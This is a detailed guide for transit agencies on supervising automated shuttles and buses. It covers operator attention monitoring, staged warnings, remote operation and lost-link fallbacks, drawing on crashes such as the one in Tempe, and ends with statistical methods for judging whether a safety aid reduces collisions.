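On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. According to the NTSB, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break.

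The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. It repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time. It therefore detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed the software to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, in case the hazard was a false alarm, and to rely on the operator in the meantime. But the software did not alert the operator until that second had passed, 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator had looked up about a second before the impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

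An earlier takeover warning, 1.2 seconds before impact, would probably still have come too late to prevent the crash. About 19 minutes before the crash, the same operator had taken control three seconds after an alert that the automation was disengaging.

A gaze monitor might have helped, mostly by warning the operator earlier in the trip. She last looked down about six seconds before impact, so a monitor with a three-second limit would have sounded about three seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that full braking had to begin about two seconds before impact to stop the car in time, which would have left her roughly one second to look up, understand the situation and brake. But she had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, seven of them for at least three seconds. Repeated warnings, or a call from a supervisor, could have made her put the phone away.

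Uber already had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The company had also reduced the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash, after installing a tablet that made it easier to take notes on the software's performance. A second operator would have made it awkward for the first to watch television, and might have seen the pedestrian.

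Automatic braking had the best chance of preventing the death. Volvo had built the car with an emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but when a British research centre tested the same model of car on a closed course, it also avoided the pedestrian dummy or slowed considerably. An agency should therefore check which of a vehicle's original safety systems still work when the automation is driving.

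### What an attention monitor measures

After the crash, Uber put two operators back in each car and installed a camera system that checks the operator's attention in real time. If the person in the driving seat looks away from the road for several seconds, the system alerts them and sends a report to a supervisor. Gaze is one of several things a monitor can measure.

| What it measures | What triggers a warning | How it errs |
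|---|---|---|
| Direction of gaze | Eyes off the road for a set time, such as three seconds | Warns during a long mirror check, but misses a person who stares ahead and daydreams |
| Eyelids and blinks | Long blinks or closed eyes | Sunglasses can hide the eyes, and looking down can resemble closing them |
| Hands and feet | No hand near the wheel or foot near the brake | A drowsy person can keep both in place |
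| Sleep and working hours | Too little sleep or too long a shift | A rested person can still stop paying attention |

Some drowsiness monitors in ordinary cars watch for erratic steering. They are no use on an automated bus, because the software does the steering.

A shorter time limit catches more lapses but also produces more needless warnings. These warnings are more personal than those in a control room because they imply that the operator is not doing their job, and they may also go to a manager. Operators are more likely to accept a monitor if the agency tells them who sees the reports, and if it uses the first few reports to adjust breaks and training.

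A simple gaze monitor that warns operators whenever they turn away from the windscreen could make the Linköping problem worse. Those operators already looked forward far more reliably than back, and the warnings would give them another reason to skip the rear view. A better monitor would use the shuttle's position to work out which directions the operator needs to check. At a junction, for example, it would accept a long look to the right and prompt an operator who had not looked right.

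Eyelid monitors have to allow for differences between people. In Linköping, blinks lengthened by 0.25 milliseconds a minute, or about 12 milliseconds over 50 minutes, and the operators differed markedly. A single limit for everyone would flag some alert people and miss some tired ones, so it is more sensible to compare each operator with their own normal blinking.

### A cue for what the operator missed

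Another approach is to warn people only when they have not looked at an important change. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested this with 25 students, most of them in military training, in a simulated command centre. Each acted as a commander protecting a convoy with the help of three simulated drone operators. An eye tracker followed the commander's gaze. A message or a flashing box appeared if the commander did not look at the relevant part of the screen within three seconds of an important change, such as the loss of a drone.

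The participants did one session with the cues and one without. Overall, they scored significantly higher with the cues on a scale that combined the convoy's condition, the time taken and the reporting of late air strikes. However, only those who had the cues in their second session, when they had already practised the task, did better with them. Those who started with the cues did about equally well in both sessions (p = .770). The cues did not significantly speed up the first decision after an interruption, the measure closest to a takeover.

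88% of participants said they had not noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the aid was unobtrusive, and suggest that people may have used the information unconsciously. This finding also leaves open whether the cues caused the improvement. The participants sat at large screens and directed drones remotely, so the experiment provides very little evidence about how quickly a bus operator would brake.

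The principle is still attractive for a bus because it does not cue an operator who has already seen the hazard, but the three-second delay would have to be much shorter. In Tempe, a cue three seconds after the software first detected the pedestrian would have come 2.6 seconds before the impact. The software also had not classified her as a hazard at that point, so the aid would have had to draw attention to every unidentified object near the road. Such an aid cannot warn about anything the vehicle's sensors have missed.

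### Warnings in stages

A staged warning starts gently and becomes more insistent. As a bus approaches the end of its mapped route, for example, a display could show that the operator will have to drive soon. A sound and a spoken instruction could follow, and if the operator did not respond, the bus could slow down and stop. Similarly, when one of Uber's test cars was about to leave its mapped area, it sounded an alert before the automation disengaged. If the operator had not taken control by the time it disengaged, the car sounded another alert and began to slow down.

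Staged warnings work well for events that the vehicle can foresee. If the first warning comes ten seconds before the end of the route, the operator of a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h has 111 metres to look up and take the wheel. When a sensor failed suddenly, leaving no time for an early warning, Uber's cars sounded a single alert as the automation disengaged.

The final stage matters most because it does not depend on the operator. On a bus, it should normally be a smooth stop, with harder braking only for a hazard directly ahead. Operators in Linköping have fallen during emergency braking, and an operator who has fallen cannot take over. A seat and a belt therefore help the operator stay ready, although the operator has to leave the seat to help a passenger with a wheelchair.

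### Knowing who is driving

Mode confusion, which Martelaro and colleagues call mode error, occurs when operators do not know which mode the automation is in. Small details can cause it. In Uber's test cars, for example, unfastening the seat belt immediately switched off the automated driving, so an operator who unbuckled to reach for something would suddenly have been driving.

The shuttles in Linköping came from two manufacturers and behaved differently at junctions where they had to give way. One model stopped and waited for the operator to confirm that the way was clear, while the other stopped only if it detected something nearby. An operator who switched between models during the day could easily expect a shuttle to stop when it would not.

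A mode display should show whether the operator or the vehicle is steering and braking, what the vehicle will do next and whether it is waiting for the operator. For the pedestrian behind the van, "Stopping for pedestrian" would tell the operator that the shuttle had detected someone. Any change of mode should also make a distinct sound, because an operator who is watching the road may not see an icon change colour.

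The display can draw the operator's attention away from the street. Operators in Linköping looked at theirs for about 5% of the time, and for about 10% at a junction where they used it to confirm that the shuttle could proceed. Ahlström and colleagues consider this reasonable, because the display shows what the vehicle has detected and lets the operator slow the vehicle down before it brakes hard. But an operator looking at the display may miss a hazard that it does not show. At the same junction, operators did not look right in 43% of passes during the first hour and 25% during the last, and did not look left in 22% and 38%. Each percentage is based on only about 24 passes, from eight operators driving three laps an hour, but the figures are a reason not to treat a tap on "proceed" as proof that someone has checked the road.

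### An override in Tokyo

An automated shuttle struck a blind Paralympic athlete in Tokyo in 2021. According to Martelaro and colleagues, this happened because the operator overrode the automation, wrongly assuming that the athlete could see and would not cross.

According to this account, the operator noticed the pedestrian but misjudged what he would do. A gaze or drowsiness monitor would not have detected a problem, and a takeover warning would have been pointless because the operator had already intervened. A display explaining why the automation was being cautious, such as "Pedestrian may cross", might have helped. But the operator might just as easily have thought the automation was being overcautious again.

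Restricting the override would have been a stronger defence. When a shuttle has stopped for a pedestrian, the operator's command could let it creep forward with its automatic braking still active, instead of handing the whole decision to the operator. However, a shuttle in a crowd might then hardly move, and the operator would need some way to get past a plastic bag that the sensors have mistaken for a person. If the operator had to hold down a button to keep the shuttle moving, they could at least stop it by letting go. Operators should also be taught that a person near the road may be unable to see or hear the shuttle, and may not behave as other pedestrians do.

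### A controller in a cupboard

In the 2017 Las Vegas collision, the operator was attentive and the shuttle stopped correctly for a truck backing towards it. The NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019) reports that 11 seconds passed between the stop and the impact. That is nearly four times the three-second response in the table above, yet the operator could do little except wave and bang on the window.

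The shuttle had no steering wheel or pedals. To move it manually, the operator needed a portable controller, which also worked the horn and was in an enclosed storage space at one end of the cabin. The operator pressed the emergency stop button, but it could only keep the shuttle where it was, in the path of the truck.

Keolis, the operating company, had told the federal regulator in its application to import the shuttle that trained drivers would be in a position to take control if necessary. The NTSB concluded that the on-board operator was not in a position to do so, and named this as a contributing cause. The main cause was that the truck driver kept reversing because he expected the shuttle to stop farther away.

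Attention monitoring and takeover warnings would have made no difference, since the operator already knew what was happening. A horn button beside the emergency stop would have been cheap and might have been enough. After the collision, Keolis told its operators to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it within reach. With the controller at hand, the operator could have sounded the horn, but it is less certain that they could have reversed away. They would have had to activate manual mode, which was not intended for emergencies under company policy, then check for traffic behind and move a shuttle full of passengers. If an agency expects its operators to do this, it has to change the policy and let them practise.

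A fair test of any emergency control is to time how long an operator in their normal position takes to use it when given an unexpected reason. The horn and the brake should each need one movement. On a full-size bus with pedals, the operator can take over just by braking, which is a good reason to keep the pedals as long as someone has to supervise from on board.

### Hours, breaks and driving practice

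Operators in Linköping rated their sleepiness every five minutes on a nine-point scale. Their ratings rose by about one point over 50 minutes of watching, but did not differ significantly between the first and last hours of the shift. Everyone had a break between those hours, which may have restored their alertness, but the study had no comparison group without breaks.

Ahlström and colleagues also followed the site's operators for two months. The operators slept less than six hours on 27% of recorded nights, yet rated themselves as sleepy before or after only about 1% of shifts. These results are probably favourable because the company had handpicked the operators for their health and dedication, gave them sustainable schedules and let them take short breaks when they needed to. Operators on a tight timetable in a large city might be considerably more tired.

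After the Tempe crash, Uber limited each operator to four hours per shift in the driving seat. Two operators can meet this limit easily by swapping seats, but an operator who works alone needs somebody to relieve them. Four hours may also be too long without a break, because sleepiness in Linköping rose measurably within an hour. A short break at the terminus after every few laps would suit a shuttle route better.

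The Straits Times reports that a safety operator's day at the transport company ComfortDelGro in Singapore's Punggol district starts at about 8 a.m. with checks and a briefing and usually ends at about 6.30 p.m. One operator found the long hours of sitting difficult at first and now gets up to stretch every two hours. The article does not give the number of breaks or the time operators spend watching a moving vehicle. Those details would be more informative than the length of the day.

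The Punggol operators must be ready to take control at any time, but they are not supposed to touch the steering wheel or brakes while the vehicle drives itself. Uber required its operators to hold their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. Hovering this way shortens the reach to the controls, but nobody can do it comfortably for hours. An armrest near the wheel and a footrest beside the brake might work as a compromise.

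Punggol's operators also record the vehicle's mistakes, such as abrupt braking or hesitation over giving way. Looking for small errors may well keep them more alert than waiting for a rare emergency. But writing the errors down takes their eyes off the road, as it did for Uber's operators once they worked alone. With an armrest button to mark when each error happened, they could add the details at the next stop.

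Operators who seldom drive lose skill at it, including the feel for how hard a particular bus brakes. In Punggol, a ComfortDelGro operator drives the vehicle manually to its starting point each morning. The Linköping operators spent about 60% of their working days on the shuttles and drove city buses or trams on the rest. Both arrangements help operators maintain ordinary driving skills, but neither provides practice in abrupt takeovers. ComfortDelGro trains its operators for three weeks in Guangzhou, and Uber added emergency manoeuvres to its training after the crash. An operator at Grab, which also runs shuttles in Punggol, had to get used to sitting on the left of the vehicle. An agency should have operators practise sudden takeovers from the seat they will use, because old habits are most likely to return in an emergency.

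PAS 1884, a guide from the British standards body BSI, covers safety operators in tests and trials of automated vehicles. An agency can use it as a starting point for its own rules. A service that runs for years also needs regular refresher training, because operators who are careful at first may come to trust the bus too much within a year.

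## What happens when the link, the aid or the operator fails

An operator in the driving seat can still brake if every screen on the bus goes dark, but a remote operator can't, because every picture and command travels over a mobile network that the transit agency doesn't control. Even when the link works perfectly, the screens may show outdated or false information, and the operator may not respond.

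### From camera to operator and back

A working link also takes time. These figures are invented but plausible for a remotely driven shuttle.

| Step | Delay |
|---|---|
| Camera records a frame | 30 ms |
| Vehicle compresses the video | 40 ms |
| Network carries it to the control room | 60 ms |
| Workstation decodes and displays it | 50 ms |
| Network carries the command back | 40 ms |
| Vehicle processes the command and the brakes respond | 80 ms |
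| Total | 300 ms |

At 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres a second, the shuttle travels about 1.7 metres in 300 milliseconds. It covers the first metre before the picture appears, so it is always further along the street than the remote driver sees. If the driver takes another second to react, the shuttle covers more than seven metres before it starts to brake.

The same delay hardly matters to an operator who approves a manoeuvre while the shuttle is stationary. In 300 milliseconds, an oncoming car at 50 km/h travels about four metres, far less than it travels while the operator studies the video. A faster network would therefore do very little for a remote assistant, though it would help a remote driver a great deal.

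*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that remote drivers control a vehicle less well as the delay grows. Proposed remedies include avoiding roads with poor coverage and slowing down when the delay rises. If the delay doubles to 600 milliseconds, for example, the shuttle has to slow to 10 km/h to keep the distance it travels during the delay at 1.7 metres. Neither remedy helps when the link fails completely.

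### When the link drops

To detect a lost link, the vehicle and the control room send each other a heartbeat, a small message that repeats at fixed intervals. If heartbeats come ten times a second and the vehicle treats the link as lost after five are missing, it detects the loss in about half a second. The vehicle has to check for the control room's heartbeat as well as send its own, because commands to the vehicle can fail while its video still reaches the control room.

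The time limit involves the same trade-off as an alert threshold. Suppose each of 50 shuttles loses its link for about a second once an hour. A half-second limit would cause 50 needless stops an hour, and a two-second limit would cause none. Two seconds is tolerable for remote assistance, where the automation can still brake, but a remotely driven shuttle at 20 km/h would travel 11 metres in that time with nobody in control.

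After that, the vehicle has to act alone. The simplest response is to brake to a standstill at once, but this can surprise the driver behind. Brettin and Braun's team simulated this with about 186,000 starting situations from recordings of real traffic on a straight urban road. In each, a car driven by a person followed a remotely driven vehicle that lost its link and braked. They used two models of the following driver, one of which braked fully after a fixed reaction time. Strong, immediate braking produced high collision rates. Drivers can often see why the vehicle ahead might brake, such as for a red light or a child in the road, but they can't see that it has lost its connection.

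The researchers make clear that these are not real-world collision rates. In every run, the link was lost at the start and nobody could steer, so the simulation doesn't show how often links are lost. It does show that an agency has to justify an immediate stop rather than assume it is safe.

Gentler braking gives the driver behind more time but needs more clear road ahead. Suppose a bus and the car behind it are both travelling at 40 km/h, and the car's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s².

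| | Bus brakes at 8 m/s² | Bus brakes at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Gap the car needs behind the bus | 17 m | 5 m |
| Clear road the bus needs ahead | 8 m | 21 m |

Standing passengers are also much safer when the bus brakes at 3 m/s². But the bus must then stay in its lane for 21 metres without a driver, and someone could step out in front of it.

Researchers in Munich have proposed a "free corridor" for when the link drops. The screen shows the path along which the vehicle would brake, and the remote driver keeps that path clear. Brettin and colleagues object that a long corridor forces the driver to go slowly and may be impossible to keep clear beside parked vehicles, while a short one requires hard braking. Ordinary driver assistance can't handle a lost link either, because automatic emergency braking only responds to an imminent collision and lane-keeping systems need a driver to supervise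 them.

### Only where the vehicle can stop by itself

A remote operator can guide an automated vehicle through roadworks outside its operational design domain, but if the link drops halfway, the automation has to find a safe way to stop in a place it wasn't designed to handle. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes this flaw in using remote operators wherever the automation can't cope, as agencies often hope to do.

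Their method, published in May 2026, gives remote operation a domain of its own:

1. The manufacturer defines the conditions in which the automation can drive.
2. It then defines the conditions in which the vehicle can still reach a minimal risk condition without the link, using either the automation or a separate on-board system built for that purpose.
3. Remote driving and remote assistance are available only within the second set of conditions.
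4. Near the edge of that set, the operator hands back to the automation if it can drive there. Otherwise the vehicle stops while it still can.

In the paper's example, the automation can handle a motorway in dry weather. A remote operator may continue in rain, because the vehicle can still stop itself safely. It can't do that in snow, so nobody may drive it then, however good the connection is.

With this method, a manufacturer no longer has to prove that the network will never fail, which would be close to impossible because the manufacturer doesn't control the masts or how many people use them. The drawback is that remote operators can help in fewer places. The on-board system also has to stop the vehicle safely in conditions the automation couldn't handle, and Brettin and colleagues recognise that such a system would in effect be Level 4. They haven't tested the method in a vehicle. One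 of them works for Vay, a company that operates remotely driven cars.

The principle is useful for the shuttle behind the delivery van, even though the operator only approves a path. The shuttle can detect traffic and brake on either side of the solid line, but if it stopped halfway past the van, it would be facing oncoming cars. Before it pulls out, it therefore needs a plan for losing the link. If the link drops before the shuttle crosses the line, the shuttle should stay behind the van. If the link drops after that, the shuttle should normally finish passing, return to its lane and stop there.

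### Old pictures and false ones

When a shuttle is stopped behind a parked van, its video hardly changes, so an operator can easily mistake a frozen picture for a live one. A heartbeat signal may not reveal the freeze, because its small messages can get through a weak link while the video stalls.

The workstation can use timestamps to detect delayed video. The vehicle marks each frame with the time the camera recorded it, and the workstation subtracts this from the current time to get the picture's age. The two clocks have to agree, because if the workstation's clock is a second behind the vehicle's, a picture that is a second old will appear to be live.

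When a picture is too old, say more than a second, the workstation should grey it out, show its age and disable the approval button. Each approval should also carry the timestamp of the picture the operator used, so that the vehicle can reject an approval that was delayed in the network for ten seconds.

Information on the screen can become outdated at different rates. If the boxes around detected objects lag half a second behind the video, the box for a cyclist riding at 18 km/h will appear 2.5 metres behind the cyclist. A passenger count from the last stop may stay accurate for several minutes if no door has opened since.

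Timestamps don't catch information that is new but wrong. The faulty track circuit in Washington supplied fresh data for five days while it missed almost every train. To catch such errors, the aid needs independent evidence, such as data from a roadside sensor that detects a cyclist when the shuttle reports an empty lane. Even then, it will miss an error that all the sources share. If the sources disagree, the aid should show the conflict and withdraw its proposal, and the shuttle should wait.

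The alert software can also crash without the operators noticing, because the screen looks the same as when there are no alerts to show. A second program can send a test alert every few minutes and sound an alarm if the test alert doesn't appear. Until the software restarts, the operators have to watch the videos themselves. In the earlier example of three operators and 50 shuttles, they could watch about 15 to 21 shuttles in total, based on the Coventry results, and would have to hold the others at stops.

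### No answer from the control room

Response timers detect unanswered requests. The vehicle starts one when it sends a request for help, and the control room's software runs another in case the request never reaches anyone's screen. If nobody accepts the request within 10 seconds, the system could repeat it with a sound. It could offer the request to another operator after 20 seconds and call the shift supervisor after 60. A shuttle standing across tram tracks would need much shorter limits.

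These timers will also run out when all the operators are busy. With three operators and 25 requests an hour, about 9% of requests wait more than a minute, so the supervisor would get about two calls an hour. A supervisor who could only note the delay would be no help, so they need a workstation and the qualifications to use it.

An operator may accept a request and then turn to a phone call before dealing with it, so a second timer should run from acceptance to the first command. Participants in the German workstation study took about 50 seconds to guide a shuttle round a parked vehicle, so a reminder after two minutes would catch most forgotten requests without hurrying operators who are still studying the street.

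Remote driving needs a faster check on the operator, who may collapse while the link is still working. The workstation could require a hand on the wheel and, if the hand is missing for a second or two, signal the vehicle to respond as it would to a lost link.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration into the Needs and Requirements of the Remote Driver*, interviewed six people who had remotely driven a 40-tonne automated truck in north-east England. In critical situations, the truck stopped before the remote driver took over. The drivers preferred requests to take over that combined a picture with a sound, and some thought vibration might also help. They also wanted to keep watching the road while the truck drove itself. The interviews don't show how quickly the drivers would have responded to these requests.

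No vehicle should treat the lack of a reply as approval. If nobody answers, the shuttle should stay where it is with its hazard lights on and tell the passengers that help is delayed. This prevents an unsafe manoeuvre but does not reduce the danger of being stopped there.

### Where a stop creates a new danger

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects 11 public reports of automated vehicles, mostly robotaxis, getting in other people's way. In Austin, Texas, one reportedly stopped in the road near the scene of a fatal shooting and blocked an ambulance crew until first responders steered it away by hand. Several others in the city pulled over because of a storm but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In San Francisco, about ten stopped at once in the narrow streets of North Beach and could not clear the road. The city's transport agency also reported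 repeated stops in traffic lanes that held up buses, light rail and streetcars.

Tandon and colleagues argue that the usual safety logic mainly covers the vehicle itself. Slowing down makes the vehicle less likely to hit something, but the logic depends on everyone else being able to adapt when it stops, and an ambulance in a narrow street can't. They want vehicles to recognise people with authority, follow gestures and spoken instructions, and get better remote assistance.

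The cases support the argument that stopping can do harm, but they don't show how often. The researchers chose them from news reports, hearings and official documents, and give no number of stops or miles for comparison. A few of the cases have little to do with stopping, such as a car driving without headlights. Another suggests that moving can also do harm. According to the text, a sudden stop made a pedestrian's injuries worse, but according to the table of incidents, the vehicle dragged the pedestrian. A rule that always sends vehicles to the kerb would therefore be dangerous too, because a vehicle that has hit someone must check that nobody is underneath before it moves.

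The proposed remedies also have limits. One gesture-recognition system was right almost 97% of the time in controlled conditions, without smoke or bad weather. Remote assistance needs a link, which may be at its worst when a crowd with mobile phones gathers around an emergency.

None of the 11 cases involves a level crossing or a tunnel, but the dangers there are easy to foresee. The responses in this table are meant for a vehicle whose own sensors and automation still work.

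| Place | Danger of standing there | Safer response | First call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level crossing | A train may not be able to stop | Enter only if there is room beyond, then keep going | Railway signaller, to stop trains |
| Tunnel | Fast traffic behind, smoke in a fire, often a weak signal | Wait outside if the link is poor, otherwise drive out | Tunnel control room, to close the lane |
| Junction | Blocks crossing traffic and trams | Clear the junction, then stop | Traffic or tram control centre |
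| Emergency scene | Blocks ambulances and fire engines | Stop well short and leave a lane free | Emergency services' control room |

A five-metre shuttle travelling at 20 km/h clears a ten-metre level crossing in less than three seconds. If the link drops there, continuing is much safer than waiting for an operator.

Passengers may also need different responses in different situations. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) lists hard braking, moving doors, electric shock, fire, medical emergencies and assault among the hazards to passengers. In a fire, they need the vehicle to stop and open its doors immediately. A passenger threatened by another may be safer if the shuttle continues to a busy, well-lit stop. People who sit in a silent, stationary shuttle for ten minutes may force the doors and step into traffic. A stop button alone can't deal with all of these situations,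 so passengers should also be able to reach a person.

### A workable fallback order

An agency could combine these responses into one order for a shuttle that loses contact on the road:

1. **Before the service starts:** Mark every place on the route where a shuttle must not stop, and the nearest place beyond it where it may.
2. **When heartbeats go missing:** The shuttle slows gently and tries a second mobile network. It does not start any new manoeuvre that needs approval.
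3. **If the link doesn't return:** The shuttle drives to the next marked stopping place, provided its own automation can do so safely. If not, it stops in its lane, as gently as the hazard allows, and switches on its hazard lights.
4. **At the same time:** The control room finds the shuttle's last position and speaks to the passengers. The intercom should use a separate phone connection, since otherwise it will probably fail with the video.
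5. **If the shuttle is in a dangerous place:** The control room first calls whoever can stop the approaching traffic, then the emergency services if anyone is hurt or in danger, and then its own recovery crew.
6. **When the link returns:** An operator checks the street and the cabin before the shuttle moves again. It should not carry out commands left over from before the failure.

If the link works but an operator doesn't answer, a colleague can take over at the last step. If the aid fails, operators can use the plain video. In both cases, the agency should hold other shuttles at stops when too few people are available to help them.

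First responders may reach the shuttle long before the recovery crew. They need a phone number on the outside that a person answers at once, and the vehicle's number in large figures so that they can tell the operator which shuttle it is. It is usually quickest for the operator to move the shuttle on the responders' instructions, but this requires a working link, so responders also need a way to move the shuttle without one.

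On a bus with a steering wheel and pedals, responders must be able to open the door, switch off the automation and drive. A small shuttle without these controls needs a portable controller that responders can reach from outside, or a brake release so they can push or tow it. A lockbox with a key that local fire crews carry would keep other people out. A light on the vehicle should show that the automation is off, because nobody should stand in front of a shuttle that might start by itself. Police officers and firefighters should also practise with the actual vehicle. San Francisco's transport agency complained that responders had to follow complex steps before they could take manual control.

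AustriaTech's *Procedure after a critical situation with an automated vehicle* (2025) sets out Austria's short procedure for test vehicles. If the vehicle still endangers other road users and nobody can move it to safety, those responsible must secure it and take the passengers to a safe place. They must then move the vehicle to a suitable location and stop the test.

### British guidance and European rules

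Britain's main guide to the technology is BSI's *System aspects for remote operation of vehicles*, known as Flex 1886, which is not legally binding. The current version, 2.0, dates from September 2024. According to its stated scope (BSI, 2024), it covers connectivity, security and the information an operator needs, and lists items for an agency's safety case, the documented argument that its service is safe enough.

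Under BSI's 2023 version, as Brettin and colleagues quote it, a remotely operated vehicle needs enough self-driving capability to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre when the link fails or degrades. That version also described stopping in a straight line as "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios". BSI withdrew it on publishing version 2.0, so an agency should take the wording for its safety case from version 2.0.

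The companion guide, BSI's *Human factors for remote operations of vehicles*, or Flex 1887, reached version 2.0 in January 2025. It covers the selection, training, assessment and management of remote operators, as well as their workstations. It applies only to development tests and advanced trials that prepare for early deployment (BSI, 2025). The published scope doesn't mention a time limit for answering a vehicle. A third guide, Flex 1888, helps developers weigh the risk of a manoeuvre against the risk of the place where the vehicle would stop. Its second version adds stops that people request and ways to communicate incidents, according to BSI's *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles*.

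Britain's Law Commission has also recognised that if a remotely driven vehicle loses its link and stops in its lane, another vehicle may hit it. It recommended that operating companies address lost links in their safety cases, but left it to the developer to show that the response is safe enough.

European rules differ between countries. An EU regulation defines a minimal risk manoeuvre as one that aims to minimise risk in traffic by stopping the vehicle "in a safe condition". A stop on a level crossing would hardly meet that definition. The German Road Traffic Act requires an autonomous vehicle to put itself into a minimal risk condition if its radio link breaks off, even if it could have continued the journey on its own. Germany's separate ordinance on remote driving requires a system for minimal risk manoeuvres in addition to automatic emergency braking, but doesn't specify what that system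 must be able to do. The Swiss Association for Autonomous Mobility says that an operator located in Switzerland must monitor a driverless vehicle there in real time, so a lost link also interrupts legally required supervision.

The rules are less precise about unanswered requests. German law sets no specific time limit even for the supervisor's duty to contact passengers after a minimal risk stop. An agency therefore has to choose and justify its own response times, ideally for each stopping place on the route.

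## Measuring whether an aid makes service safer

A transit agency can set a time limit for responding to a stopped shuttle and check whether its operators meet it, but this doesn't show whether faster responses prevent injuries. Researchers usually measure ratings, awareness or response times because these can change within an afternoon, while a serious collision may not happen for years.

### From a better rating to fewer injuries

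An aid affects safety through a chain of steps, and a gain at any step can disappear before the next.

| Step | What researchers can count | How a gain can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Interface ratings | Scores on a questionnaire | People may like a tidy screen that leaves out the cyclist |
| Awareness | Hazards that operators name correctly | An operator can see the cyclist and still misjudge the gap |
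| Response time | Seconds from request to command | A quick answer can be wrong |
| Decisions | Unsafe approvals and needless refusals | The vehicle's own checks may already stop most bad manoeuvres |
| Near misses | Close passes and hard braking | The near misses that disappear may be the harmless ones |
| Collisions | Reports and insurance claims | A bus can avoid a car by braking so hard that a passenger falls |
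| Injuries | People who need treatment | |

In this invented example, remote operators answer 100,000 requests without an aid and 100,000 with one. Another vehicle hits a standing shuttle once every million seconds, and one unsafe approval in 200 ends in a collision.

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Average time a shuttle stands | 50 s | 30 s |
| Collisions while standing | 5 | 3 |
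| Unsafe approvals | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Collisions after unsafe approvals | 5 | 10 |
| All collisions | 10 | 13 |

With the aid, shuttles stand for 40% less time, but collisions rise by 30%. The aid would look successful in a study that measured only response time. It would have to keep unsafe approvals to at most 1,400 to avoid doing harm overall. That limit counts all collisions equally, although a car that bumps into a standing shuttle usually does less damage than a shuttle that hits a cyclist.

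Whether an aid appears to make service safer can also depend on what researchers measure. In the Coventry simulation, the amber border reduced both needed and unneeded interventions, so it would look harmful to a researcher who counted only needed interventions and helpful to one who counted only unneeded ones.

### Why collisions take years to count

Suppose two groups of shuttles drive the same distance, one with the aid and one without. If the aid makes no difference, about half of all collisions will involve the group without it. If it halves collisions, that share rises to two-thirds. Researchers need enough collisions to tell two-thirds from a half:

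number of collisions = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(2/3 × 1/3)) / (2/3 − 1/2))² ≈ 68

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a nonexistent effect to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real halving. After rounding up, the trial needs about 46 expected collisions without the aid and 23 with it.

At one collision per 100,000 vehicle-kilometres, each group has to drive about 4.6 million kilometres. Ten buses that each drive 50,000 kilometres a year would take nine years, by which time the agency would probably have replaced both the buses and the aid. Detecting a smaller reduction of 20% would take 70 years with ten buses in each group, because the trial would need about 350 collisions without the aid and 280 with it.

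Including minor collisions gives a trial more collisions to count, but the aid can't influence many of them. Suppose the aid halves the collisions it can influence, and these are half of the total. The total then falls by only a quarter, and a trial that counts every collision takes more than twice as long to detect the effect as one that counts only the relevant half. Someone who doesn't know which vehicles had the aid should decide which collisions are relevant, so that hoping the aid works can't bias the decision.

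A period without any collisions also says less than it seems to. If the expected number of collisions is x, the chance of seeing none is e^−x, which falls to 5% when x is about 3. This gives the rule of three:

highest plausible rate = 3 / distance driven without a collision

If ten buses together drive 500,000 kilometres in a year without a collision, their highest plausible collision rate (the upper limit at 95% confidence) is still 6 per million kilometres. To show that the rate is below one per million kilometres, they would have to drive for six years without a collision.

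### Collision warnings on Washington State's buses

The closest field evidence comes from buses with human drivers. Spears, Lutin and colleagues (2017), in *Active Safety-Collision Warning Pilot in Washington State*, fitted 38 buses at eight agencies with a camera system called Shield+. The system showed a yellow light when it predicted that the bus would hit a pedestrian or cyclist within 2.5 seconds. If the predicted collision was within one second, the light flashed red and an alarm sounded. The system also warned of vehicles ahead. From April to June 2016, the buses drove 352,129 miles (about 567,000 kilometres).

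Three of the buses, in Spokane, recorded warnings without showing them to the driver, because the agency was concerned about how drivers would react. Two of these sent usable data, covering 17,070 miles, and served as the comparison group. They recorded 328 forward-collision warnings per 1,000 miles. The buses that showed warnings to the driver recorded 93, or 72% fewer, and their rate of pedestrian warnings was 43% lower.

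Spears and colleagues give no margin of error for these reductions. A margin based on the thousands of warnings would be misleadingly narrow, because the comparison depends on two buses in one city. If those buses ran on busier routes than buses elsewhere, they would have recorded more warnings even with identical driving.

None of the equipped buses hit a pedestrian or cyclist, while the other buses at the seven agencies in the state's transit insurance pool hit nine. But those agencies' fleets drive about six million miles in three months, so at the same rate the equipped buses would have had only about half a collision of this kind in their 352,129 miles. The same agencies average one reportable collision per 812,335 miles. By the rule of three, driving 352,129 miles without one is compatible with a rate almost seven times as high. Spears and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too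 short to show an effect on collisions. Detecting a halving of the collision rate would take about three years, with all seven agencies taking part and half of their buses equipped.

The equipped buses had ten minor incidents, such as clipping mirrors and hitting construction cones. According to the researchers, none was the type that triggers a warning, so counting them would have revealed nothing about the system.

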